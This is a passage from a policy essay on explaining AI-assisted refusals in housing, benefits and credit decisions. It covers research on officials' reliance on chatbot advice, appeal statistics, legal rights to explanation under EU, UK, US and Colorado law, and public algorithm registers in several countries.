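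Participants in those two experiments could watch the system succeed or fail. An applicant usually gets one decision and one letter, so she has little except the letter to judge the system by. Nourani and colleagues also found that how meaningful an explanation seemed changed how accurate people thought the system was, regardless of its actual accuracy. A fluent paragraph from a current language model will probably seem meaningful.

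An office that wants fewer appeals has a reason to send soothing letters. The computer scientist Adrian Weller warned of "an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) warn in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* that designers could use explanations to deliberately deceive users for someone else's benefit. An office can cause the same harm unintentionally, for instance by choosing the version of a letter that gets the best satisfaction scores.

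Suppose the housing office refuses 1,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly. The invented figures below show how many people might appeal after each of three kinds of letter.

| Letter | Appeals against the 800 sound refusals | Appeals against the 200 wrong refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Soothing but empty | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Reasons that people can check | 160 | 160 | 320 |

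In the lower two rows, the soothing letter leaves 140 people with a wrong refusal they never contest, compared with 40 for the checkable letter, yet both results would please a manager who counts appeals. To tell the letters apart, the office has to compare appeals against sound refusals with appeals against wrong ones. It could write notices for closed cases where it knows the correct result, add mistakes to some, and see which ones volunteers would appeal. Belton and colleagues recommend testing people's decisions in this way rather than relying on self-reported confidence.

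### How far officials follow AI advice

The sample letter names an officer who read the full file. This protects Ms Varga only if he can tell when the AI's draft is wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this ability in 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but don't decide applications.

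Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49 percent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent) got 57 percent right, and those with the most accurate ones (96 to 100 percent) got 76 percent right.

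Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was 0.04, or almost none. They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not vary significantly with its quality, so they rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered correctly only 65 percent of the time.

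To see whether advice helps overall, let *c* be the share of questions people get right alone, *a* the share they get right after a correct suggestion and *b* the share after a wrong one. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, then

accuracy with advice = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Advice improves on working alone only if *p* is greater than (c − b) / (a − b). The table applies this to the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

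| Questions | Alone | After a wrong suggestion | After a correct suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot helps the caseworkers on hard questions, because they know so little on their own, but one that is right three times out of four makes them less accurate on easy questions. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so 81 percent is a rough figure. The result on easy questions still matters for officials who decide cases, because they know their own programme better than these caseworkers did and would find more of the questions easy, though chatbots may also be more accurate on those questions.

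Nava, whose chatbot inspired the study, had built a tool that answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers also asked a sample of 89 questions in open-ended form, the tool's accuracy on them fell from 85 to 76 percent. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a separate test about food assistance, the best general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5, scored 71.7 percent in June 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, so current ones may do better.

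Some mistakes would be hard for any reader to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven models on referring people to social services. The best model chose exactly the right services in 67.5 percent of cases, but no model searched with all of the person's requirements in more than 38.75 percent of cases. An omitted requirement can affect whether the person is eligible for the service, and an adviser who sees only the referral has no sign that the model left it out.

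Quoting the policy word for word next to each suggestion might help, and Gosciak and colleagues are testing this. Readers would need time to check the quotation, though, and 37 percent of their participants failed a demanding attention test. Quoting also doesn't help if the software chooses the wrong passage. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could not correctly identify which case notes contained information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Daniel Horvat would therefore need to search Ms Varga's file himself, not just read the passages the AI selected.

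The Los Angeles results come from close to ideal conditions, since the caseworkers did not have to write prompts and experts had reviewed the suggestions beforehand. In ordinary use, people may also use such tools less over time. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, caseworkers tended to use Nava's chatbot less as a 14-week pilot went on. Officials can't choose to use a tool less if their software puts its recommendation at the top of every file.

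An office can adapt the experiment to its own staff by occasionally inserting a draft it knows is wrong and recording whether the reviewing officer catches it. It has to stop those drafts before they reach an applicant. If officers miss half of them, the office can't honestly tell Ms Varga that human review protects her from the AI's mistakes.

### Adopting reasons that a model wrote

One view is that it shouldn't matter if a model drafted an official's letter, because officials have long signed letters that other people drafted. A judge may use a clerk's draft, and people still regard the reasons as hers if she has read the papers and agrees.

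Two essays on American administrative law broadly accept this, with conditions. Both mainly concern policy-making and general regulations, so they apply to an individual refusal only by analogy. They start from the requirement that an agency must not act in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which means it must consider the important aspects of a problem and give an explanation that fits the evidence.

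Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to judge an agency's explanation on its face. If the explanation is coherent and fits the evidence, a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI, unless something outside the explanation suggests that the agency relied on AI too much. They also warn that staff may be unable to confirm that a model's justification is faithful. An agency takes less risk if the model sets out several options with their advantages and disadvantages and the agency chooses among them. They advise agencies to disclose the model, its inputs and how staff reviewed its output.

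In *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese argues that the US Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully base a new ozone limit on ChatGPT's answer alone. When asked, ChatGPT recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. The agency would first have to validate that answer, which for a one-off policy choice means analyzing the evidence and alternatives just as it would without AI. For narrow tasks that recur many times, an agency can instead measure how often the tool is right. If the tool proves better than people, Coglianese thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

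Housing decisions recur, so Ms Varga's office could validate its tool in this second way. But a good record on past cases is evidence only that the tool's recommendations are right. A tool might recommend the right service 95 percent of the time and still give the wrong reason for many of its recommendations. The notice has to contain the reason, so the office would have to check the reasons separately, against the file and with matched-pair tests.

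It also matters whether the reasons came before the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's decision by the grounds on which the agency acted, so lawyers can't defend it later on better ones. If Daniel Horvat clicks "refuse" and a model then writes two paragraphs of reasons, he may be signing grounds on which nobody acted. He meaningfully adopts the reasons only if he has them before he decides, checks each finding against the file and is prepared to change the result if one fails. He also has to know where they came from, which the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities did not when he received ChatGPT's rationales.

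A judge who doubts a sentence in a clerk's draft can ask the clerk why it is there, and the clerk may remember, but a model would only generate another explanation. So the officer has to check a model's draft more thoroughly than a colleague's, and a short record of what he checked and changed would help a reviewing officer see whether he did.

### What appeal figures can prove

An appeal tests the stated reasons harder, because someone compares them with new evidence. The best recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide public health cover to many older and disabled Americans. These plans often require *prior authorization*, which means the insurer must approve certain treatments before a patient can have them. Some insurers use AI to review the requests.

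KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, 7.7 percent of the total. Only 11.5 percent of the refusals were appealed. The insurers hear these appeals themselves, and they fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the refusals they reconsidered.

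Insurers reversed about 81 percent of the refusals that people appealed in 2024, but the share of all refusals that were wrong may be much lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The reversals numbered about 380,000, or 9 percent of all refusals. The share of wrong refusals would be at most about 9 percent if all the refusals that nobody appealed were sound, and about 81 percent if they were as weak as the ones people appealed. We can't tell from these figures which is closer to the truth. The plaintiffs in a 2023 class action against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, alleged that its prediction tool had an error rate of 90 percent, a figure they took from the share of refusals reversed on appeal.

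Even a reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. But if the insurer didn't tell the patient which document was missing, the notice was still flawed, because with that information she could have sent the document without an appeal.

The figures are even weaker evidence about AI. Insurers report only totals for each government contract, with no breakdown by type of treatment, and the published data don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest. The reversal rate has also been above 80 percent every year since 2019, before insurers could have used today's language models, although some already had older prediction tools. Appeal results also vary widely by insurer. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6 percent of refusals and won 51.0 percent of those appeals, while appeals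 against Centene succeeded 95.5 percent of the time. Differences in paperwork or treatment mix could explain this variation as easily as differences in software.

A low reversal rate on appeal does not show that the original decisions were sound. The reviewer may have relied on the same AI summary as the first official, or the people with the strongest cases may not have appealed because their letters didn't explain the decision.

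To learn how many refusals are wrong, an institution has to look at cases that nobody appealed. Suppose the housing office draws 300 unappealed refusals at random and gives the full files, without the AI's output, to experienced officers. If they find 60 wrong refusals, the error rate is 20 percent, plus or minus about 4.5 points. To test whether the AI causes the errors, the office could randomly assign new applications to officers with or without the AI recommendation, then use the same kind of review to compare error rates.

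The office should also record why each appeal succeeded. If most successful applicants sent a missing document, the office should use its notices to ask for it earlier. If many corrected the same kind of error, such as an interview summary that left out nights spent in a car, the software that writes the summaries is probably at fault.

Appeal bodies should look closely when an office changes its reasons during an appeal. Suppose Ms Varga proves she spent 16 nights in the car and sends a full doctor's note, and the office then refuses her because of old rent arrears that were in her file from the start. Either the first notice left out a reason or the office has found a new one to defend the result. The appeal body should ask for the original AI output and the officer's record of what he checked, and should not let the office rely on the arrears until Ms Varga has had a chance to respond.

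## Legal rights to an explanation

An appeal body can hold the housing office to its first reasons only if the office had to give reasons. Public offices must often give reasons, whether or not they use AI. In England, the Housing Act 1996 requires councils to give reasons when they decide an issue in a homelessness application against the applicant. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an agency must notify people of its reasons before it stops their welfare payments. These rules don't cover private lenders or employers, and they don't require an office to say that it used software.

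Newer laws on automated decisions go further on both points. They differ in when they apply, what the institution has to disclose, what it may keep secret and who can enforce them.

### When an official signs the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both public offices and private companies. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 describes these as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. Article 22 prohibits these automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

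Oddly, the word "solely" means that Ms Varga has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the AI tool works if Daniel Horvat reads her whole file and makes up his own mind. She has that right if he approves whatever the tool recommends, but she can't tell from outside which he did.

An institution can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 exempt a recommendation from Article 22 if a person reviews it and considers other factors before deciding. Zwenne (2022) stresses that this human involvement must not be merely symbolic. The Dutch data protection authority took the same position in a 2025 draft, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted.

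Two Dutch courts disagreed about one such review. Uber had dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud and said that employees on its risk team had examined each case. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this as human involvement. In 2023 the court of appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. The court expected Uber to prove the review was real, which helped the drivers a great deal because they could not have known what the risk team did.

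*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, concerned a person who was refused a loan after the bank received a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank usually wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

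The court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* therefore reads the judgment as covering lenders whose human staff follow the score. On this reading, a bank employee's signature does not by itself take the score outside Article 22. That is reasonable, but the court didn't specify how often staff have to follow a recommendation for Article 22 to apply. The score was also a numerical probability, and nobody knows yet whether the court would treat a paragraph written by a language model the same way.

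Officials might agree with 97 percent of a tool's recommendations simply because it is usually right, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether they rely on it. How they respond to its wrong recommendations is better evidence. Reliance can also depend on which outcome the tool recommends. At ICE, officers followed the tool mainly when it recommended detention. If European law had applied to them, a detained person would have had a strong argument that the officers drew on the tool, while a released person would have had a weak one.

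Colorado set a lower threshold in Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026 and which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The law covers automated output that "materially influence[s]" a decision about matters such as a job, a loan, insurance or public benefits. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, whether or not an official signs the decision.

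However, the Colorado law exempts administrative tools that institutions use only to summarise or organise information for human review. This is a large exception, because a fact omitted from a summary can determine the outcome of a case, as it did in Ms Varga's. It is also unclear whether the law would cover her application. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of the bill, includes housing among the covered decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's list for the signed law does not, although supported housing might count as an essential government service.

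Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It entitles people to an explanation when an institution makes a significant decision about them based on output from a listed high-risk system. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A tool that only does preparatory work for an assessment can be exempt from the high-risk classification, unless it profiles people.

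The right in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that amendments had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for others. A lawyer would probably have only a weak argument that Article 86 already applies. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems seem to have been postponed too.

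| Law | When the right to an explanation applies | Effect of an official's approval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | A genuine review ends the right |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | A genuine review ends the right |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision is based on a listed high-risk system's output | None |
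| US credit law | A lender refuses credit, with or without software | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated output materially influences the decision | None, but tools that only summarise are exempt |
| California's privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | A qualified review ends the right |

California's rules on automated decisions impose duties from 1 January 2027. For a human review to qualify under them, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company can check its practice against these requirements more easily than against the word "symbolic". The rules apply only to businesses, so they wouldn't help someone dealing with a public housing office.

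### What the explanation has to contain

In 2025 the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was good, so the refusal made no sense to her.

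The EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person it assessed can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The agency can't refuse because its system is too complicated. Giving her a formula or a list of every computational step isn't enough, because she couldn't follow either. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable her to challenge the decision.

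Legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because it mentions that right only in its non-binding preamble. The judgment largely answers that question. It also suggests that an institution might satisfy the duty to explain with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would help only if it covered every independent ground for refusal.

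The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on such explanations in April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026), the guidelines would require two forms of explanation. PPC Land describes the draft as distinguishing general from specific explanations, and Ms Varga's notice contained neither.

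American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do so. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

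In effect, that commentary requires faithfulness. A lender that has a language model write a convincing paragraph about an applicant's debts has not complied if it refused the applicant for a different reason. Yet the same commentary says that a lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they may not pick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Congress has not changed the duty to give reasons, so a lender that doesn't know why its model refused someone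 still has a legal problem, though it has less reason to expect the bureau to take action.

Colorado's law requires institutions to say less about their reasons and more about the software. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the institution has to explain the decision and the technology's role in it, and tell the person how to request more information and use her rights. She can then ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data and for a human review, though the institution has to provide the review only if it is commercially reasonable, and only to that extent. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the content and format of these notices by 1 January 2027. Until he does, an institution can't be sure whether "our system assessed your application and contributed to the result" is enough.

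### Trade secrets and other exceptions

Dun & Bradstreet had resisted CK's request by citing its trade secrets. Austria's data protection act generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains, but the CJEU rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

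This division of labour is sensible because an applicant can't judge whether a secret she hasn't seen is genuine. But it is slow and requires the authority to have staff who understand scoring. Still, Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

An American judge suggested another solution in a 2017 case about Houston's schools. The school district rated its teachers with a private company's secret software and could dismiss them for poor ratings, and the teachers had no way to check their scores. The judge let their due process claim proceed. He wrote that if secret scores are incompatible with due process, the court should strike down the policy of relying on them without making the company reveal its secrets. The parties settled, so the idea remains a suggestion. It would let the vendor keep its secret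 and rightly make the agency responsible for finding a tool it can explain.

The vendor's secrets often don't include what the institution itself contributed to a decision. A housing office, for example, can disclose the facts it relied on, its cut-off and the instructions it typed without revealing anything about how the vendor trained the model.

Colorado's law protects source code, model weights and trade secrets. It also excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction. That exclusion could matter a good deal with language models, because they mix facts and opinions in the same sentence. If a summary describes Ms Varga's income as "unstable", she might have to argue that this is a statement of fact before she could have it corrected. The law also exempts certain uses of software to prevent fraud, so a person whose account a fraud filter has blocked may get no explanation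 under it, even if she loses a month's income.

### Who can enforce the right

European regulators have penalised that kind of automatic blocking. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises a decision that the Dutch authority published in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that these were prohibited automated decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped the violations.

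CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. On the authority's findings, the case was easy under Article 22, so the fine gives little guidance on cases where an official looks at a recommendation for thirty seconds. A Dutch class action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, may test other limits of the article. In it, a foundation claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

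The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the maximum is 4 percent. Uber has appealed and may never pay the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. The complaint behind the Uber case dates from 2020. A driver who lost his income in 2019 needed help within weeks, and a fine paid to the state would not compensate him.

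The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets American borrowers sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, and until 2030 he generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. Elon Musk's company x.AI sued to block the previous version of the law, and the court ordered the attorney general not to enforce either version over violations that occur before the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. As of May 2026, x.AI had signalled that it would file a new request.

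European protection may weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a prohibition into a list of conditions under which institutions may decide automatically. Britain has already made a similar change. Since February 2026, its version of the GDPR has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as the institution provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The UK regulator consulted on guidance about the change until the end of May (ICO, 2026).

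### One refusal under three laws

Suppose Ms Varga finds a private flat and applies for a loan to pay the deposit. The lender's language model reads her application, payslips and bank statements and writes a half-page summary for the loan officer. The summary makes no recommendation, but it describes her income as irregular and omits the permanent job she started last month. The officer refuses the loan without opening the payslips, although he could have. To compare the laws, imagine this happening in both Denver and Vienna in early 2027.

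In Denver, federal credit law applies whether or not the lender used a model. The lender has to give the applicant the principal reason, "irregular income", or tell her she can ask for it. It doesn't have to mention the summary. But the reason is specific enough for her to see the mistake, and she can reply with her new employment contract.

The lender would argue, probably successfully, that Colorado's law doesn't apply because the model only summarised information for human review. If the summary had ended with "high risk of default" and the officer had relied on it, the lender would have had to announce its use of the system beforehand and explain the system's role within 30 days of the refusal. Ms Varga could then have asked for a review by a trained person, who would have had to consider the primary evidence, including the payslips, and not simply defer to the output. That one added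 sentence would have given her substantially more rights, although the omitted job caused the harm in both cases.

In Vienna, she could argue that the officer drew so strongly on the summary that the lender must explain the logic behind the summary. The lender would reply that the officer was free to check the file and that a summary is not a score. It's hard to predict who would win. She can find the mistake without winning that argument, because the rest of Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month, whether a person or a machine made the decision. That copy should include what the summary says about her, and Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected.

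A newer EU directive on consumer credit requires member states to give borrowers, from 20 November 2026, a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of their data. This wording avoids the dispute about "solely", but only for loans.

| Law | What the lender must tell her without being asked | What she can get by asking |
|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | The specific reasons, or her right to request them | The specific reasons, if the lender has not sent them |
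| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably nothing about this summary; the model's role if it had rated her | If it had rated her, data corrections and a human review |
| GDPR | That it uses her data and why, and the logic if the decision was solely automated | A copy of her data, including the summary's contents, and corrections |

The vendor that supplied the model also has duties, mostly towards the lender. Where Colorado's law applies, the vendor must document the system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data. Under the GDPR, if the vendor only processes data on the lender's instructions, the lender remains responsible for explaining the decision. If the vendor sells its own assessments to many lenders, as SCHUFA does, Ms Varga may be able to demand an explanation from it directly.

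### Whether a lawful explanation is any use

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use information about an algorithm, and a right they can't use may give a false impression of control. Edwards and Veale put more hope in placing duties on the institutions that build and run the systems.

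Much of the law supports their criticism. An American lender can comply by giving "length of residence" as its reason, which doesn't tell the applicant whether she has lived somewhere too briefly or how long would be enough. CK had to go to court over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Rights that depend on a request also don't help people who have never heard of them. The Dutch authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, according to PPC Land.

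The criticism is weaker when the mistake is a wrong fact. In Belton and colleagues' credit experiment, nearly everyone caught this kind of mistake from a simple list of the data. Access to one's own file therefore seems more valuable than an explanation of the system's logic, and the law already provides that access more reliably.

An explanation helps little when a decision applies a bad rule to correct facts. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how the social security agency automatically checked applicants' bank accounts and treated any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. The number of recipients fell from an initial 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022. The article attributes the drop to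 the new application process, although a lower income limit probably contributed.

An applicant could have been given an accurate explanation ("your bank account received R500 in May") and still not have got the grant. Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules themselves. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

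## Publishing the rules, and what publication costs

The two South African organisations could challenge the grant's bank checks because the government had written them into published regulations. Ms Varga's housing office has published its three criteria for supported housing, but not the instructions and settings of the software that drafts a finding on each. If the instructions or settings contain another rule, a tenants' association or a journalist has little chance of spotting it.

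### What a public record would contain

To learn the rules of an AI-assisted process, an outsider needs enough detail to run an invented household through it and see the result. The housing office could provide most of that detail in a record like this one.

| Entry | What the office might publish |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The software drafts findings on three criteria; an officer decides |
| Criteria and definitions | "No safe place to sleep" includes a car, a tent and a sofa the family has been told to leave |
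| Prompts | The full instructions for the interview summary and for each finding |
| Sources supplied | The whole application form, interview notes and doctors' letters; no earlier decisions |
| Model and version | Vendor, model name, dated version and temperature |
| Cut-offs | 14 nights out of 30; no score |
| Test results | March 2026: 1,000 files with and without a charity's help; approvals differed by 1 point (interval −1 to 3) |
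| Changes | 15 June 2026: added "car" to the definition; 22 of 500 closed files changed from "not met" to "met" |

The log of changes would help people the office has already refused. Ms Varga got her refusal in May, so she would learn from the June entry that the office now treats a night in a car differently and that she should ask it to review her case again.

Even a complete prompt leaves out what the model learned in training, so the record also needs test results, including those from tests that found nothing. If the office has tested for charities and for names but never for unanswered questions, an advice organisation can see that from the list and ask for the missing test.

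### Britain, Canada and France in 2026

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that the government first published in 2021. Departments fill it in for each tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public, and post the record in a central collection. The template covers the tool's purpose, role in the decision, model, data and performance, but a department can complete it without publishing a system prompt.

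*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires publication by central departments and some of the public bodies attached to them, known as arm's-length bodies. The government only recommends it for everyone else, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Councils decide homelessness applications in England, so an office like Ms Varga's could lawfully leave the template blank.

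Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, applies to federal systems that make or support decisions. Before a department starts using such a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The version in use in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards (Government of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*). Departments must update their answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. These updates come close to a log of changes, although a new model version that does the same job might not count as a change of function.

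The answers produce a score, which determines which safeguards are compulsory. A system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53 percent, which puts it at level III, or high impact. If the department also earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and the system drops to level II. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force until June 2025 required a person to make the final decision at level III but not at level II.

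The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, but on questions about risk it gives a department that doesn't know how its system works a better score than one that has found a problem. The published assessment shows how risky the department considers its system, but may not show what would get an application refused.

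France comes closest to requiring publication of the rules themselves. A 2016 law requires public bodies to publish online "les règles définissant les principaux traitements algorithmiques", the rules that define their main algorithms, when they base individual decisions on those algorithms. data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'inventaire des principaux traitements algorithmiques*, official guidance last updated in 2021, explains that an algorithm is "main" if it concerns many people or has serious effects on some. Spreadsheets and paper scoring grids count as algorithms. The duty applies to bodies with more than 50 full-time staff and local authorities with more than 3,500 residents, with exceptions for matters such as national defence, the detection of offences and the security of computer systems.

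French public bodies must also mention the algorithm in the decision itself. The model wording in data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* includes a link to the published rules, so an applicant who has just been refused can go straight to them. Other countries could copy this at little cost.

French law is less clear about language models. The guidance predates the use of chatbots in public offices and assumes that someone can write down the operations an algorithm performs. A system prompt that guides every decision seems to count as a rule under the law. But the duty, as the guidance describes it, is to publish rules, not to test the system, so it doesn't cover an unnoticed penalty for unanswered questions.

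### How many agencies comply

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026) transcribes a French parliamentary hearing in March 2026 with Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of a voluntary group that tracks public algorithms. She told the deputies that the law provides no penalty for a body that ignores it. Seventy volunteers had helped compile an inventory of 120 systems and had found a budget for only 14. In her experience, the state often publishes least about the most critical systems.

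Britain has published more. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, a May 2025 post on the Data in government blog, reported 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a spring 2026 post on the OECD's website, reported 125. An unofficial collection by Tesseract Academy contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

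Nobody can turn these counts into a compliance rate, because no independent list shows how many tools should have records. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. That total excludes tools used by arm's-length bodies, tools introduced later and any that a department overlooked.

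Australian freedom of information law already requires federal agencies to publish the rules and practices they use in decisions that affect the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, as a member of the public might. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, states that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None of the 23 had published guidelines or policies on automated decisions.

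Some of the 19 agencies may not have automated any decisions. They had legal authority to do so, but the reviewers did not ask whether they used it. The reviewers found outside evidence of undisclosed automation at only two agencies, so the number that automated without disclosing it is between 2 and 19. The finding that agencies lacked guidelines is firmer, since even the four that acknowledged automating had none. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies will have to disclose when a computer program makes or substantially shapes a significant decision about someone, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

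Under Australian law, an agency may not disadvantage a person by applying a rule that it should have published but didn't, if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known about the rule. Suppose Ms Varga had applied to an Australian federal agency that gave lower priority to applicants who left questions blank, and the agency had not published that rule as required. She could have filled in the blanks had she known, so the agency could not hold them against her. But she would have to find out about the rule before she could invoke this protection.

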